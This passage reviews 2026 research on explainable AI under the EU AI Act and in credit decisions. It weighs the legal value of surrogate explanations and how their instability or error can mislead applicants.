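The law may also allow more than one kind of explanation. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) notes that legal explanations can go beyond causes and be written for an average customer, and it ranks methods by how well their properties fit the Act's requirements. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), however, argues that technical explanations do not give credit applicants knowledge they can act on, and reports that tax lawyers found such explanations completely unlike the ones they normally work with.

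*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) goes further, arguing that an explanation that varies arbitrarily between similar cases is worse than none because it only looks like transparency. The paper treats this instability as unavoidable when a simple model approximates a complex one. That claim is too broad, because a bank that fits a single decision tree to its model and keeps using it will always give identical applicants identical reasons. Those reasons can still be wrong, and their consistency could make them more persuasive.

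The harm from a wrong explanation depends on what the recipient does with it. An applicant who pays off a debt because of a faulty surrogate explanation, and is then refused again, would have been better off without it. A reviewer who can correct the data and rerun the model would lose a few minutes to the same mistake.
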